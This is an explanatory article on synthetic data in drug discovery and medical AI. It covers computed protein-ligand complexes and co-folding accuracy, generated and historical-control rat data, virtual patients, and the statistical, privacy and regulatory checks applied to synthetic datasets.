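Synthetic complexes can also contain no laboratory measurement at all. Khiari, Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Protein-Ligand Complex Generation for Deep Molecular Docking*, made complexes of this kind to train docking programs, which work out where a molecule sits in a protein. They proceeded as follows:

1. Cut a piece of one to ten amino acids out of a known protein structure, leaving an artificial pocket.
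2. Check with another program that a drug-like molecule could plausibly bind there.
3. Fill the pocket with a molecule of similar shape from a library of about 10 million, or with a new one designed by either of two AI generators.
4. Remove the molecule and have a physics-based program put it back. Discard the complex if the program can't get within 2 Å of the original position.
5. Discard any remaining complexes that a classifier can tell apart from experimental ones.

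Only 11% to 17% of the complexes passed step 4, depending on the method used to fill the pocket. The docking program is trained to predict a position that was itself computed, so if the molecule would really bind elsewhere, or not at all, the program is trained on a wrong answer.

The team retrained two docking programs on the surviving complexes and compared them with versions retrained on experimental structures. Smina, which scores positions with a simple formula, did about equally well with either training set. This is weak evidence that the synthetic complexes are realistic, because the team adjusted only five numbers in the formula, and all five stayed close to their original values. Gnina, a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, did slightly worse with the synthetic complexes. Neither program improved significantly on conventional methods.

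Khiari and colleagues note that the experimental training set contained many pockets almost identical to those in the tests, which gave it an advantage. They also acknowledge that the pockets in their own complexes kept the shape they had before the new molecule was added, whereas a real protein often shifts slightly to accommodate a molecule.

A physics simulation can supply a computed affinity as well as a structure. In Ryczko, Zin and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Experimental Binding Affinity Predictions with Synthetic Data*, a largely SandboxAQ team extended SAIR with about 80,000 absolute free energy calculations. Such a simulation gradually switches off the forces between the molecule and its surroundings, once in the protein and once in water. The difference gives the binding energy $\Delta G$, which is related to the dissociation constant $K_d$ by:

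$$\Delta G=RT\ln K_d$$

$R$ is the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole, which is common in such calculations, changes $K_d$ by a factor of about 5.4. Using the energies as labels for untested molecules would train a model on errors of that size. A badly placed molecule would increase the error, and SAIR has no experimental structures to start from because its developers left out pairs that already had one.

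Ryczko and colleagues improved predictions by using the computed energies as extra inputs. They also trained models on synthetic and experimental complexes together, after removing SAIR entries that overlapped with public benchmarks. This improved results on those benchmarks, which contain real measurements. Training on every computed complex did not improve results, but training on only the high-confidence ones did, as Hsu and colleagues had found.

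The docking complexes added neither new measurements nor binding energies, which probably helps explain why they led to no improvement. But the studies used different models and tests, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

### Why a plausible structure can be wrong

A molecule can be placed backwards in the right pocket, or in the wrong pocket, and still pass PoseBusters because its bond lengths are normal and no atoms overlap. The 97% pass rate for SAIR therefore shows that Boltz-1x rarely produces physically impossible structures, but not how often it puts the molecule where it really binds.

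A molecule may be potent because its chlorine atom fills a hollow in the enzyme. If the computed structure has the molecule the wrong way round, the chlorine points into the surrounding water instead. A model trained on this structure could learn to associate chlorine exposed to water with stronger binding, and a chemist using the model might then spend weeks making molecules with chlorine in the wrong place.

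Tau, a protein that forms tangles in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, is an extreme case in SAIR. Boltz-1x predicted well over a thousand different binding sites on it for 345 molecules. Most of tau has no fixed shape, so it may have no well-defined site for most of these molecules. Each structure can look reasonable by itself, and the problem is obvious only when someone compares them.

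A co-folding model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its prediction is correct. In HiQBind, only 85.9% of Boltz-1x's single-chain predictions with a confidence above 0.9 closely matched the experimental binding site, even though Boltz had trained on these complexes. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested seven co-folding models that each made 25 predictions per complex. When some of the 25 were right and some wrong, choosing the one with the highest ipTM, a confidence score, gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random.

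Confidence scores were somewhat better for identifying which complexes a model had got right at all. ipTM averaged 0.76 at this, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hsu and colleagues were more optimistic because their confidence threshold still worked on unfamiliar complexes, but they tested only one model on single-chain proteins and defined success differently.

Broster and colleagues got better results by checking whether repeated predictions agree. For each prediction, their CORE Score takes the distances in ångströms to the three most similar ones, and counts any distance above 2 Å as 2. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of these distances over all the predictions, then:

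$$\text{CORE Score}=1-\frac{\bar{d}}{2}$$

The CORE Score is 0.9 if every prediction has three others 0.2 Å away, and 0 if no two predictions are within 2 Å of each other. It averaged 0.87 at identifying complexes whose top prediction was correct, compared with 0.76 for ipTM. It needs no experimental structure, so a chemist could use it to filter a new training set.

Even when all 25 predictions were within 0.5 Å of one another, 93% were correct, so close agreement does not guarantee a correct structure. Applying the method to SAIR with 25 predictions per pair would also require five times as many structures as the dataset now has.

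### Memorised structures and inflated scores

A co-folding model can do well on a test because it has seen something very similar in training. The Runs N' Poses benchmark, which Hsu's and Broster's teams both used, is designed to detect this. It contains 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended, sorted by how closely the pocket and the molecule's position resemble anything in that data. According to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), the benchmark's developers found that the models largely memorise how molecules bind.

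*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) compares several recent models on FoldBench, a general benchmark, and on the least familiar complexes from Runs N' Poses. The table shows how often each model's most confident prediction was right.

| Model | FoldBench | Least familiar complexes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61% | 29% |
| Protenix | 63% | 21% |
| ESMFold2 | 64% | 28% |

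Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of four models. When ESMFold2 produced the final structure, the success rate on FoldBench rose to 68%, but on the least familiar complexes it only equalled AlphaFold 3's 29%.

An overall score can therefore favour a model that does worse on unfamiliar complexes. Suppose 80 of 100 test complexes are familiar. One model gets 75% of the familiar complexes and 30% of the others right, or 66 in total. Another gets 85% and 10% right, or 70 in total. The second model scores higher, but the first would be three times as likely to give a chemist the right structure for an unfamiliar enzyme.

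The same happens with predictions of affinity. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) grouped proteins into families with similar sequences and counted each family's structures in PDBbind. The correlation between measured affinities and those predicted by Nesso-1, a recent model, rose from about 0.1 for the least-studied families to about 0.5 for the best-studied. In families with five or fewer structures, a simple collection of decision trees with no structural input outscored Nesso-1, 0.41 to 0.32.

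A model can even score well with no information about the molecule. When the team split the data at random, most protein families appeared in both the training and test sets, and a model given only the protein reached a correlation of about 0.64. It had learned which families tend to have potent molecules. When the team kept whole families out of training, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33.

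Memorisation explains only part of the fall in accuracy on unfamiliar proteins. Smina learned nothing from these protein families during the experiment, yet it placed the molecule correctly for 62% of unfamiliar targets, compared with 86% of familiar ones, so the unfamiliar targets were harder to begin with. Missing input also contributes to the fall. Co-folding models normally receive the sequences of related proteins, which give clues to a protein's shape. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues supplied these to Boltz-2, a newer version of Boltz, its success rate rose from 2% to 46% on 50 unfamiliar targets and stayed at 66% on familiar ones.

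These results limit what a synthetic training set can add. Computed structures are most reliable for proteins that researchers have already studied closely, so strict filtering will tend to keep structures of those proteins and remove structures of unfamiliar ones. An affinity model trained on the remaining structures may improve on most benchmarks and still fail on a new kind of enzyme.

### The best predictors in late 2026

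The largest reported advance on unfamiliar complexes comes from Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February that its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest category of Runs N' Poses. If AlphaFold 3 gets between a fifth and a third of such complexes right, IsoDDE may still get roughly half of them wrong. IsoDDE also predicted affinity more accurately than physics simulations, without an experimental structure, in far less time and at far lower cost.

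IsoDDE is proprietary, so outside researchers can't simply use it to rebuild SAIR. The closest open alternative is OpenDDE, which Aureka AI Research released in July. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports accuracy on a par with IsoDDE, but Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenDDE Online* notes that the work focuses mainly on how proteins bind to one another and to antibodies. Jang and colleagues' results on FoldBench fit this description. Of their four models, OpenDDE was the best at predicting how antibodies bind, with a 59% success rate, but the worst with drug-like molecules, at 55%.

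Better structures have not yet led to a drug that Isomorphic Labs has tested in people. When the company announced $5 billion in new funding on November 17, it reported positive preclinical results and said it was moving towards its first clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

Our chemist could start by counting the public structures for the enzyme's family. If there are hundreds, an open co-folding model and a strict filter could turn existing measurements into useful training data. If there are only one or two, it would probably be better to spend the money on an experimental structure of the enzyme with a molecule bound to it. The chemist could then model similar molecules on that structure, as BindingNet does, and check whether the co-folding model puts the original molecule in the right place.

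## Simulated toxicity and animal data

A molecule that binds tightly to the overactive enzyme could still be useless or dangerous in a patient. The gut and liver may stop most of a swallowed drug from reaching the enzyme, and the rest travels to every organ and comes into contact with thousands of other proteins. The body can also turn a safe molecule into a harmful one. The liver converts a little of the painkiller paracetamol into a toxic by-product and normally neutralises it at once, but an overdose uses up the neutralising substance and liver cells die. A computed structure of paracetamol bound to its target wouldn't show this.

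Little public data exists on drugs' toxic effects in humans, so drug companies rely heavily on animal studies. Researchers have tried generating synthetic animal results, reusing data from control animals in old studies, and simulating how a drug moves through the bodies of virtual people.

### Generated rats

AnimalGAN, developed mainly at the FDA's toxicology research centre, generates blood test results for rats that never existed. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *A generative adversarial network model alternative to animal studies for clinical pathology*, trained it on 6,442 real rats that had received one of 110 compounds. To test a new molecule, it works as follows:

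1. Describe the molecule with 1,826 numbers calculated from its structure, then add the dose level (low, medium or high) and the length of treatment (3 to 28 days).
2. Feed these and some random noise to the generator, which produces 38 blood measurements for one virtual rat.
3. Discard impossible rats, such as those whose types of white blood cell add up to more than 105%.
4. Average 100 of the remaining virtual rats to get the result for that treatment.

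The team tested AnimalGAN on 28 other compounds. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the generated results scored 1.00 against the real ones. But real results from two different treatments typically scored 0.98 against each other, because rats' blood is much the same whatever they have been given. A better test is whether the generated and real results lead to the same conclusion about each measurement. For measurements related to liver damage, they agreed 96% to 100% of the time. This could still overstate AnimalGAN's accuracy, since a program that always predicted "no effect" would also score well if most treatments left most measurements unchanged.

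AnimalGAN's conclusions also matched 82.85% of those from DrugMatrix, a separate rat database, across 355 compounds. Conclusions from the two real databases matched 81.20% of the time for the 70 compounds they shared. By this measure, AnimalGAN was about as reliable as repeating the experiment in another laboratory.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict a rare harm to people. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, was withdrawn because it damaged some patients' livers, while two similar drugs stayed on the market. The team simulated 100,000 rats for each drug and counted those with abnormally high levels of ALT and AST, or of bilirubin. ALT and AST are enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells, and bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails.

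| Virtual rats with a raised level, out of 100,000 | Troglitazone | Pioglitazone | Rosiglitazone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | 1,230 | 1,820 | 1,467 |
| AST | 7,413 | 4,315 | 4,591 |
| Bilirubin | 3,421 | 2,083 | 2,215 |
| Bilirubin, plus ALT or AST | 375 | 161 | 158 |

The team saw the last row as agreeing with the rates of liver injury in people, which it gives as 1.9%, 0.26% and 0.25%. This agreement is weak evidence, because a random ranking would put troglitazone first a third of the time, and troglitazone came last on ALT, the more liver-specific of the two enzymes. The 100,000 generated rats are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the generator learned from only about five real rats per treatment.

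### Control rats from past studies

A standard rat study has three groups that receive different doses of the drug and a control group that receives only the liquid used to deliver it. The controls make up a quarter of the animals. Virtual control groups replace some or all of these controls with data from past studies. Despite the name, the data usually come from real rats, much as external control arms in human trials use data from real patients.

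VICT3R, a partly EU-funded project, is collecting the records. It brings together 37 organisations, started in September 2024 and is due to run for 42 months, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research website. By December 2025 its database contained data on 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies, mostly of rats, as Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026) report in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*.

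Researchers test the idea by re-analysing finished studies. They replace each study's own controls with a random draw of past control rats of the same strain, sex and starting weight. They then repeat the original statistical tests, usually with 100 or more different draws, and check whether the findings stay the same.

Virtual control groups, which replace a study's control animals with controls from past studies, can hide a drug's effect. In *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* (2023), Gurjanov, Kreuchwig and colleagues at Bayer re-analysed a study in which a drug had raised blood calcium in rats at the two higher doses. The real controls averaged 2.57 millimoles per litre and the high-dose rats 2.69. The past controls also averaged 2.69, so the effect usually disappeared when the researchers used them instead. In 15% of random draws from the past controls, the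 medium dose even appeared to lower calcium.

The cause was a change of anaesthetic. Before 2017 the laboratory used carbon dioxide, which can raise calcium, before taking blood. It then switched to isoflurane, which can lower calcium. The standard data files didn't record the anaesthetic, so the researchers had to look it up in each study's report. The table shows how often the virtual controls gave the same statistical result as the real ones.

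| Control group | Low dose (no effect) | Medium dose (calcium raised) | High dose (calcium raised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rats, either anaesthetic | 52% | 2% | 5% |
| Past rats, isoflurane only | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| Half real controls, half past rats with similar calcium levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when the past rats had been given the right anaesthetic, about a quarter of the draws produced a false effect at the low dose. Keeping half the real controls solved the problem, because the researchers used those animals' calcium levels to choose the past rats and didn't need to know about the anaesthetic. However, it also halves the number of animals spared, from 20 to 10 in a study of 80 rats.

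Dammann and colleagues suggest looking for sudden jumps in past control values and using only the rats recorded after the latest jump. This should catch a change as large as Bayer's, but it can detect a shift only if the shift is fairly large and enough data follow it.

Virtual controls can also produce false findings. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed two 13-week studies from a Korean institute. In one, the drug had not affected body weight, but treated males differed significantly from the virtual controls at 12 of 14 weigh-ins because the past rats used as those controls had grown at a different rate. For blood and similar laboratory tests, only 25% to 40% of the statistical results matched those from the original controls. The paper still reports 100% reproducibility for these tests by its own measure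 of biological relevance. That measure is lenient because it can count a change in the opposite direction as reproduced if the change is within normal variation.

The largest of these re-analyses, *Analysis of rat toxicology studies* (Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues, 2026), covers 40 Roche studies. The researchers made 657 comparisons of liver enzymes between treated and control rats, with 100 virtual control groups for each. They deliberately matched the rats loosely, ignoring the laboratory and the supplier. In 46.9% of comparisons, all 100 groups gave an effect within the original result's confidence interval, and in 2.6% none did. Keeping half the real controls raised the first figure to 76.7% and left only one comparison in which no group agreed with the original result. Many of the original control groups had just four to six rats of each sex, so the confidence intervals were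 wide and agreement was fairly easy.

All the complete disagreements occurred where the real controls had unusual enzyme levels. If only those few rats were unusual, the virtual controls may have given the better answer. But if something in the laboratory had affected every rat in the study, only real controls would have revealed it. In one Roche study, the female controls lost an average of 4 grams, while matched rats from past studies gained about 20. The treated rats also grew poorly, so a comparison with virtual controls would have made the drug look like the cause.

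The EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026) accepts virtual controls for one limited purpose, the preliminary rat studies that companies use to choose doses for the main safety study. When companies re-analysed eight rat studies for the application, some findings disappeared, such as raised white blood cell counts at the high dose, and new ones appeared, but the highest dose judged safe never changed. This is partly because deaths and severe tissue damage usually determine that dose, and toxicologists can recognise these without a perfect control group. The test wasn't fully blind, since the original study directors decided whether the lost and new findings mattered. Eight studies are also too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 31%.

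The EMA's consultation closed in May 2026. According to slides from VICT3R, the agency has also advised the project to aim directly at replacing all the controls in main safety studies, where a mistake would matter more.

AnimalGAN's successor generates data for control rats instead of treated ones. *GanCtrl* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict an untreated rat's blood results from those of a treated rat in the same study. Both rats would have had the same anaesthetic, food and handling, so this could avoid Bayer's problem. But the model has to separate the drug's effect from the study's normal levels when given only results from treated animals.

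Conclusions based on GanCtrl's controls agreed with those based on real controls 70% of the time, compared with 69% for past control rats from the same laboratory and 61% for past control rats from mixed laboratories. GanCtrl therefore seems most useful when a laboratory has too few past controls of its own. For liver enzymes, it detected 97.3% of the effects on ALT but only 45.2% of those on GTP. Chandra and colleagues tested it only on male rats at the highest dose, and not on drugs that cause severe or irreversible damage.

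### Virtual people

Pharmacologists usually simulate how much of a drug reaches each organ with a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model, which treats the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow. For a simple organ such as muscle, the equation is:

$$V\frac{dC}{dt}=Q\left(C_{blood}-\frac{C}{K}\right)$$

$C$ is the drug's concentration in the organ, $V$ is the organ's volume and $Q$ is the blood flow through it. $K$ is the ratio of the drug's concentration in the organ to its concentration in the blood once the two have balanced. If $K$ is 3, the drug accumulates until its concentration in the organ is three times that in the blood. The liver's equation also subtracts the drug that liver enzymes break down.

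A simulation typically works like this:

1. Measure in the laboratory how well the drug crosses gut cells and how quickly liver enzymes break it down.
2. Create virtual people whose weight, organ sizes, blood flows and enzyme levels vary as they do in real populations.
3. Give each one a virtual dose and solve the equations for every organ over time.
4. Compare the results with blood levels in the first real volunteers and correct the model.
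5. Simulate situations that nobody has tested, such as a child's dose or a combination with another drug.

These models are most established for drug combinations. Suppose the body clears a drug from 20 litres of blood every hour, and one liver enzyme accounts for 80% of that clearance. If a second drug blocks 90% of the enzyme's activity, clearance falls to $4+0.1\times16=5.6$ litres an hour. The patient's exposure to the first drug rises by a factor of 20/5.6, or about 3.6, so a doctor might cut its dose to roughly a quarter.

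When the FDA approved the blood cancer drug ibrutinib in 2013, the evidence on combining it with other drugs came partly from simulations. The company had tested ibrutinib in people alongside a strong blocker of the enzyme that breaks it down, and used simulations to predict the effect of weaker blockers. The label's dosing advice drew on both the human tests and the simulations.

This works because the equations describe well-understood processes and researchers can check them against real blood levels. But the model predicts only how much of a drug reaches the liver, not whether the drug will harm it. It could also predict the wrong dose for our hospital's patients if their metabolic disease changes how they break down drugs by an amount nobody has measured.

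### Harms too rare to appear in the data

Suppose a drug causes severe liver injury in 1 in 10,000 patients. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74% chance that none of them is injured. In that case, a generator fitted only to those trials would have no examples of the injury to learn from. If a million people later took the drug, about 100 would be injured.

Statisticians have a simple rule for what a trial without any cases can rule out. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

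$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no cases among 3,000 people, the risk could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the true risk in the example. If our hospital gave the drug to all 60 of its patients and saw no liver injury, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 20.

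Generating virtual patients doesn't lower the limit. If someone generated a million of them from the 3,000 real patients, found no injuries and applied the rule, they would conclude that the risk was at most 3 in a million. The real data are still consistent with a risk more than 300 times as high.

A generator trained on many drugs can do somewhat better. If a new molecule resembles one that damaged rats' livers, AnimalGAN might predict similar damage. But it can't predict harm that doesn't show up in its 38 blood measurements, and some injuries depend on human biology that rats lack. The antibiotic flucloxacillin injures the liver in roughly 1 in 10,000 users. Daly and colleagues showed in 2009 that the risk is about 80 times as high in people with a particular variant of an immune gene. Ordinary rats lack this variant, so generating more synthetic data on them would not reveal the added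 risk.

### Moving away from animal tests

Simulated data that perfectly imitated a rat study would repeat its mistakes. In 2000 Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people. Animal tests had shown a corresponding problem for 71% of the toxic effects, but rodent tests alone had shown one for only 43%. A generator that detected 90% of the effects that rodent tests caught would therefore detect about 39% of all the human effects, assuming it detected none of the others by chance.

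FDA Commissioner Marty Makary went further, saying that animal testing has "a poor track record of predicting safety and efficacy in humans" (PharmTech, 2026). The criticism is partly justified, but Olson's figures don't count the people protected when animal tests kept harmful molecules out of human trials.

In its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, the FDA favours computer models, laboratory tests on cells, and organs-on-chips (small devices containing living cells). The agency wants animal studies to become the exception within three to five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). For now, it encourages companies to submit results from the new methods alongside animal data, which should help show where the two differ.

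A year later, the FDA (2026) announced that it had achieved its main first-year goals. *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (FDA, 2026) describes policies that eliminated unnecessary six-month monkey studies for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of protein drug. The agency has also used existing evidence more often to replace some cancer studies, which can take over 1,000 animals per product. These reductions in animal use seem to come mostly from dropping studies judged to add little, rather than from simulating their results.

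In late 2026, animal studies are still a normal part of developing a drug like our chemist's, which is a small molecule and so does not benefit from the new antibody policy. If the laboratory has enough well-matched past controls, the chemist could use fewer rats in the preliminary dose-finding study.

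## How synthetic data are checked and regulated

Suppose our hospital has set aside the records of 15 of its 60 patients, generated 600 synthetic records from the other 45, and wants to send the synthetic table to the university that will train the diagnostic model. Seven checks are needed before a doctor relies on that model, and several work poorly with so few real patients.

### Documentation of source and purpose

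The easiest check is a written record of where the data came from and what they are for. The hospital would record that the 600 rows come from 45 adults treated in one place, so that researchers don't mistake each row for a separate patient. It would also record how doctors diagnosed the patients, which generator it used and with what settings, and that nobody should use the table to study children.

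The record should also state whether researchers will ever see the real data. Castagno and colleagues distinguish "no-release" projects, which share only synthetic data, from "delayed-release" projects, in which researchers start on synthetic data while they wait for permission to use the real records. They suggest that weaker privacy guarantees may be enough for delayed release if the final validation uses real data. That is true only if everyone who receives the synthetic table will later get the real one. Delayed release more clearly improves accuracy, because researchers should discover errors when they rerun their analysis on the real records.

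Data can be fully documented and still be bad. Documentation also can't include what nobody noticed, such as the change of anaesthetic that altered blood calcium in Bayer's rats.

### Comparing distributions

Next, the hospital compares the synthetic columns with the real ones, one at a time, in pairs and all together. A common mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant difference as a match. Suppose 9 of the 45 real patients (20%) have seizures but only 72 of the 600 synthetic ones (12%) do. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so someone could report "no significant difference" even though seizures are two-fifths less common in the synthetic data. With 4,500 real patients, the same gap would be clearly significant. The hospital would do better to decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate.

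For images, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the lists for real images ($r$) and synthetic ones ($s$):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together. A lower result is better. Because the formula uses only $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, it can miss other differences unless the numbers follow a bell curve. Tam and Engelhardt (2025) found in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* that the numbers for chest X-rays don't follow one.

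The FID is also calculated over a whole set of images, so a few bad ones barely change it. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025), by FDA scientists, covers two sets of synthetic mammograms with FIDs in the usual range of 10 to 50. Some of the images still contained distorted shapes, and neither set quite matched the real distribution of breast area.

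*Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes ScoreCard, a free toolkit from the same agency. It reports several properties of a synthetic image set separately instead of merging them into one score. One of these properties is the constraint violation rate, the share of synthetic cases that break at least one medical or anatomical rule. If 30 of our 600 synthetic patients had at least one impossible value, the rate would be 5%.

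ScoreCard can take its limits from the range of the real data, but with only 45 patients, doctors should set them from medical knowledge instead. On any one blood test, a new real patient has a 2 in 46 chance (4.3%) of falling outside the range of the 45 earlier results. With 20 unrelated tests, about 59% of new real patients would fall outside at least one range. A generator with a violation rate of zero would therefore produce patients who are far too typical.

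### The November 2026 test for synthetic images

A newer statistical tool, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compares the structure of images. Yulia Gel, Jaidev Goel and colleagues built it by combining statistics with computational topology, the study of how shapes connect, according to *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026), a text from Virginia Tech.

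Topological methods typically keep only the pixels above a brightness threshold, count the separate patches and the holes in them, and repeat this as the threshold falls. If a generator broke the fine strands of tissue in a mammogram into fragments, the synthetic images would have too many patches even if their average brightness was right. Statisticians can then test whether the counts differ between real and synthetic images by more than chance would explain.

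Gel's team tried the tool on synthetic and real mammograms at different radiation doses. The hope is that makers of new scanners could replace some patients with synthetic images in the trials they run for the FDA, and Gel wants such trials "to reach the same conclusions we would get with real people". That is a much higher standard than requiring the images to be similar. If a generator reproduced breast tissue accurately but made small tumours slightly too easy to see, its images could closely match real ones overall, but a trial that used them would still overstate how many cancers the scanner finds. The announcement gives no error rate for the tool and no example of a trial that reached the same conclusion with both kinds of image.

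The team is talking to the FDA, whose device centre is among the funders, about a version for device reviews, but that isn't an endorsement. Other statisticians are working on the same problem. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a method that treats each brain scan as a continuous mathematical function. The method revealed systematic differences between real and generated scans.

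### Expert review

*A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* recommends that companies have specialists try to tell real images from synthetic ones and look for anatomical mistakes. Of the 160 imaging studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed, only 50 included evidence from human readers, while 101 reported an automated check of image quality.

Expert reviews can also be too small to show whether synthetic images pass as real. In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, two experts each labeled 20 photographs of the inner eyelid as real or synthetic. Half were synthetic, and the experts got 50% and 60% right. The paper concludes that neither could reliably tell the difference, but with only 20 photographs, the second expert's true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

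A larger test, reported in *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), had a different result. Two radiologists in specialist training judged 260 scans, half of them synthetic. The lesion shapes they recorded were very similar in the two groups, with a difference of 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the radiologists could tell real scans from synthetic ones better than chance. They must have relied on something they weren't asked to record, and a diagnostic model could learn to rely on it too.

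Experts usually look at one case at a time, so they may not notice that a whole kind of patient is missing. Our hospital should therefore also show its reviewers the full set and ask which kinds of patient are missing. The doctors who know the disease best may recognise their own patients, so a specialist from elsewhere would be a better judge.

Synthetic images can be useful for training even if they wouldn't fool an expert. Ktena's synthetic skin photographs improved a diagnostic model, although dermatologists found half of them too poor in quality to diagnose. Requiring synthetic images to be indistinguishable from real ones makes more sense for evidence in a regulatory submission than for training data.

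### Results by subgroup

A model can perform well overall but fail for one group, so the hospital should report errors separately by sex, age and severity. Suppose 7 of its 15 test patients are under 40 and the model detects 6 of them. Publishing "6 of 7" would be more honest than publishing a sensitivity of 86%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 97%.

The hospital can at least count how many real people each synthetic group came from. ScoreCard's "consistency" measure instead compares how complete the records are in different groups, so it would not detect a group whose records were complete but all wrong.

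### Attacks on privacy

Before the table leaves the hospital, staff should test whether they can use it to identify people in the source data. They should also test whether an attacker could infer sensitive facts about someone, as Baschet and colleagues recommend. With only 45 people to protect, staff can run these tests on each person and report the worst result, because an average could hide one badly exposed patient.

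If the hospital removed that patient and generated the table again, other patients who had been safe could become exposed. Carlini and colleagues showed this effect in 2022 by removing the most exposed records from a model's training data. The hospital would therefore have to rerun all the attacks after every change, including refitting the generator to all 60 patients once testing is over.

### Real patients, here and elsewhere

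The university's model then has to detect the disease in the 15 real patients. Fifteen are too few to measure its accuracy well, and holding them back also leaves the generator with a quarter fewer patients to learn from. *Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) notes that a model's bias is hard to assess because small datasets are difficult to split.

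Even a large test set from the same hospital would share its blind spots, such as milder cases that its doctors don't recognise.

For external validation, the hospital could send the finished model to the clinic abroad, so that no patient's record would have to cross a border. The clinic's staff would run the model on their 30 patients and on several hundred people without the disease, then send back the numbers of cases detected, cases missed, false alarms and correct all-clears.

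External validation doesn't show that using the model helps anyone. A model might identify patients six months earlier without changing their treatment or outcomes. To find out whether it helps, doctors would have to use it in routine care and track what happens to their patients.

### How often researchers run these checks

Castagno and colleagues audited 37 studies that had generated tables of synthetic patients and applied them to a clinical problem. Of these, 34 used only internal validation and three included external validation. None tested a model prospectively in routine care. The table shows how many studies covered the audit's other subjects.

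| Subject | Not covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Fairness between groups | 23 | 8 | 6 |
| Regulation | 23 | 8 | 6 |

According to the individual ratings, no study combined external validation with a formal privacy model and an explicit evaluation of fairness. One appendicitis study's researchers said they had used synthetic data to enable external validation, but the audit counted the study's validation as internal.

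The privacy figures are less alarming than they look, because 22 of the studies mainly used synthetic data to enlarge a training set, and such data need not leave the hospital. But the audit lists five studies as examples of privacy-preserving data sharing, and only two of them used a formal privacy model. The audit also uses "formal" loosely, to cover differential privacy, re-identification tests and k-anonymity, an older rule that requires each record to match at least $k-1$ others on certain columns.

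The audit could count only what researchers reported, and some may have done more. Published studies probably also overrepresent successes. Castagno and colleagues screened 500 records and found no study that had re-evaluated a published synthetic dataset on independent real data.

TRUST-SD, a proposed reporting checklist, has seven parts: intended use, source data, generation method, utility, privacy, fairness and regulation. Researchers may skip items that don't apply if they explain why, and how they plan to release the data determines which parts are essential.

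TRUST-SD is preliminary. Castagno and colleagues derived it from the gaps they found and want clinicians, data scientists, regulators and patients to refine it through a modified Delphi process, in which a panel votes in several rounds. It would make weak evidence easier to spot but can't strengthen it, so our hospital could complete every item and still have only 15 test patients.

### What regulators accept

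Baschet and colleagues write that there are no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patients as evidence that a drug or device works, and that regulators want findings from synthetic data confirmed on real data. Regulators are more open to synthetic data in supporting roles.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible.

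Suppose a company wanted to replace half of a placebo group with generated patients. The risk would be high because the decision about the drug would rely heavily on the generator, and a mistake could put a useless drug on the market. Using the same generator to estimate how many people to recruit would be much less risky. The FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery, so a chemist could train a model on computed structures without following it. FDA guidance generally isn't binding, even when final.

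The FDA makes some synthetic data itself for its work on medical devices. In 2018 Badano and colleagues at the agency simulated 2,986 women to compare ordinary mammography with a 3D version. The 3D version did better, as it had in an earlier trial with 400 real women. The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists later work on generating cohorts of "digital humans" for imaging trials.

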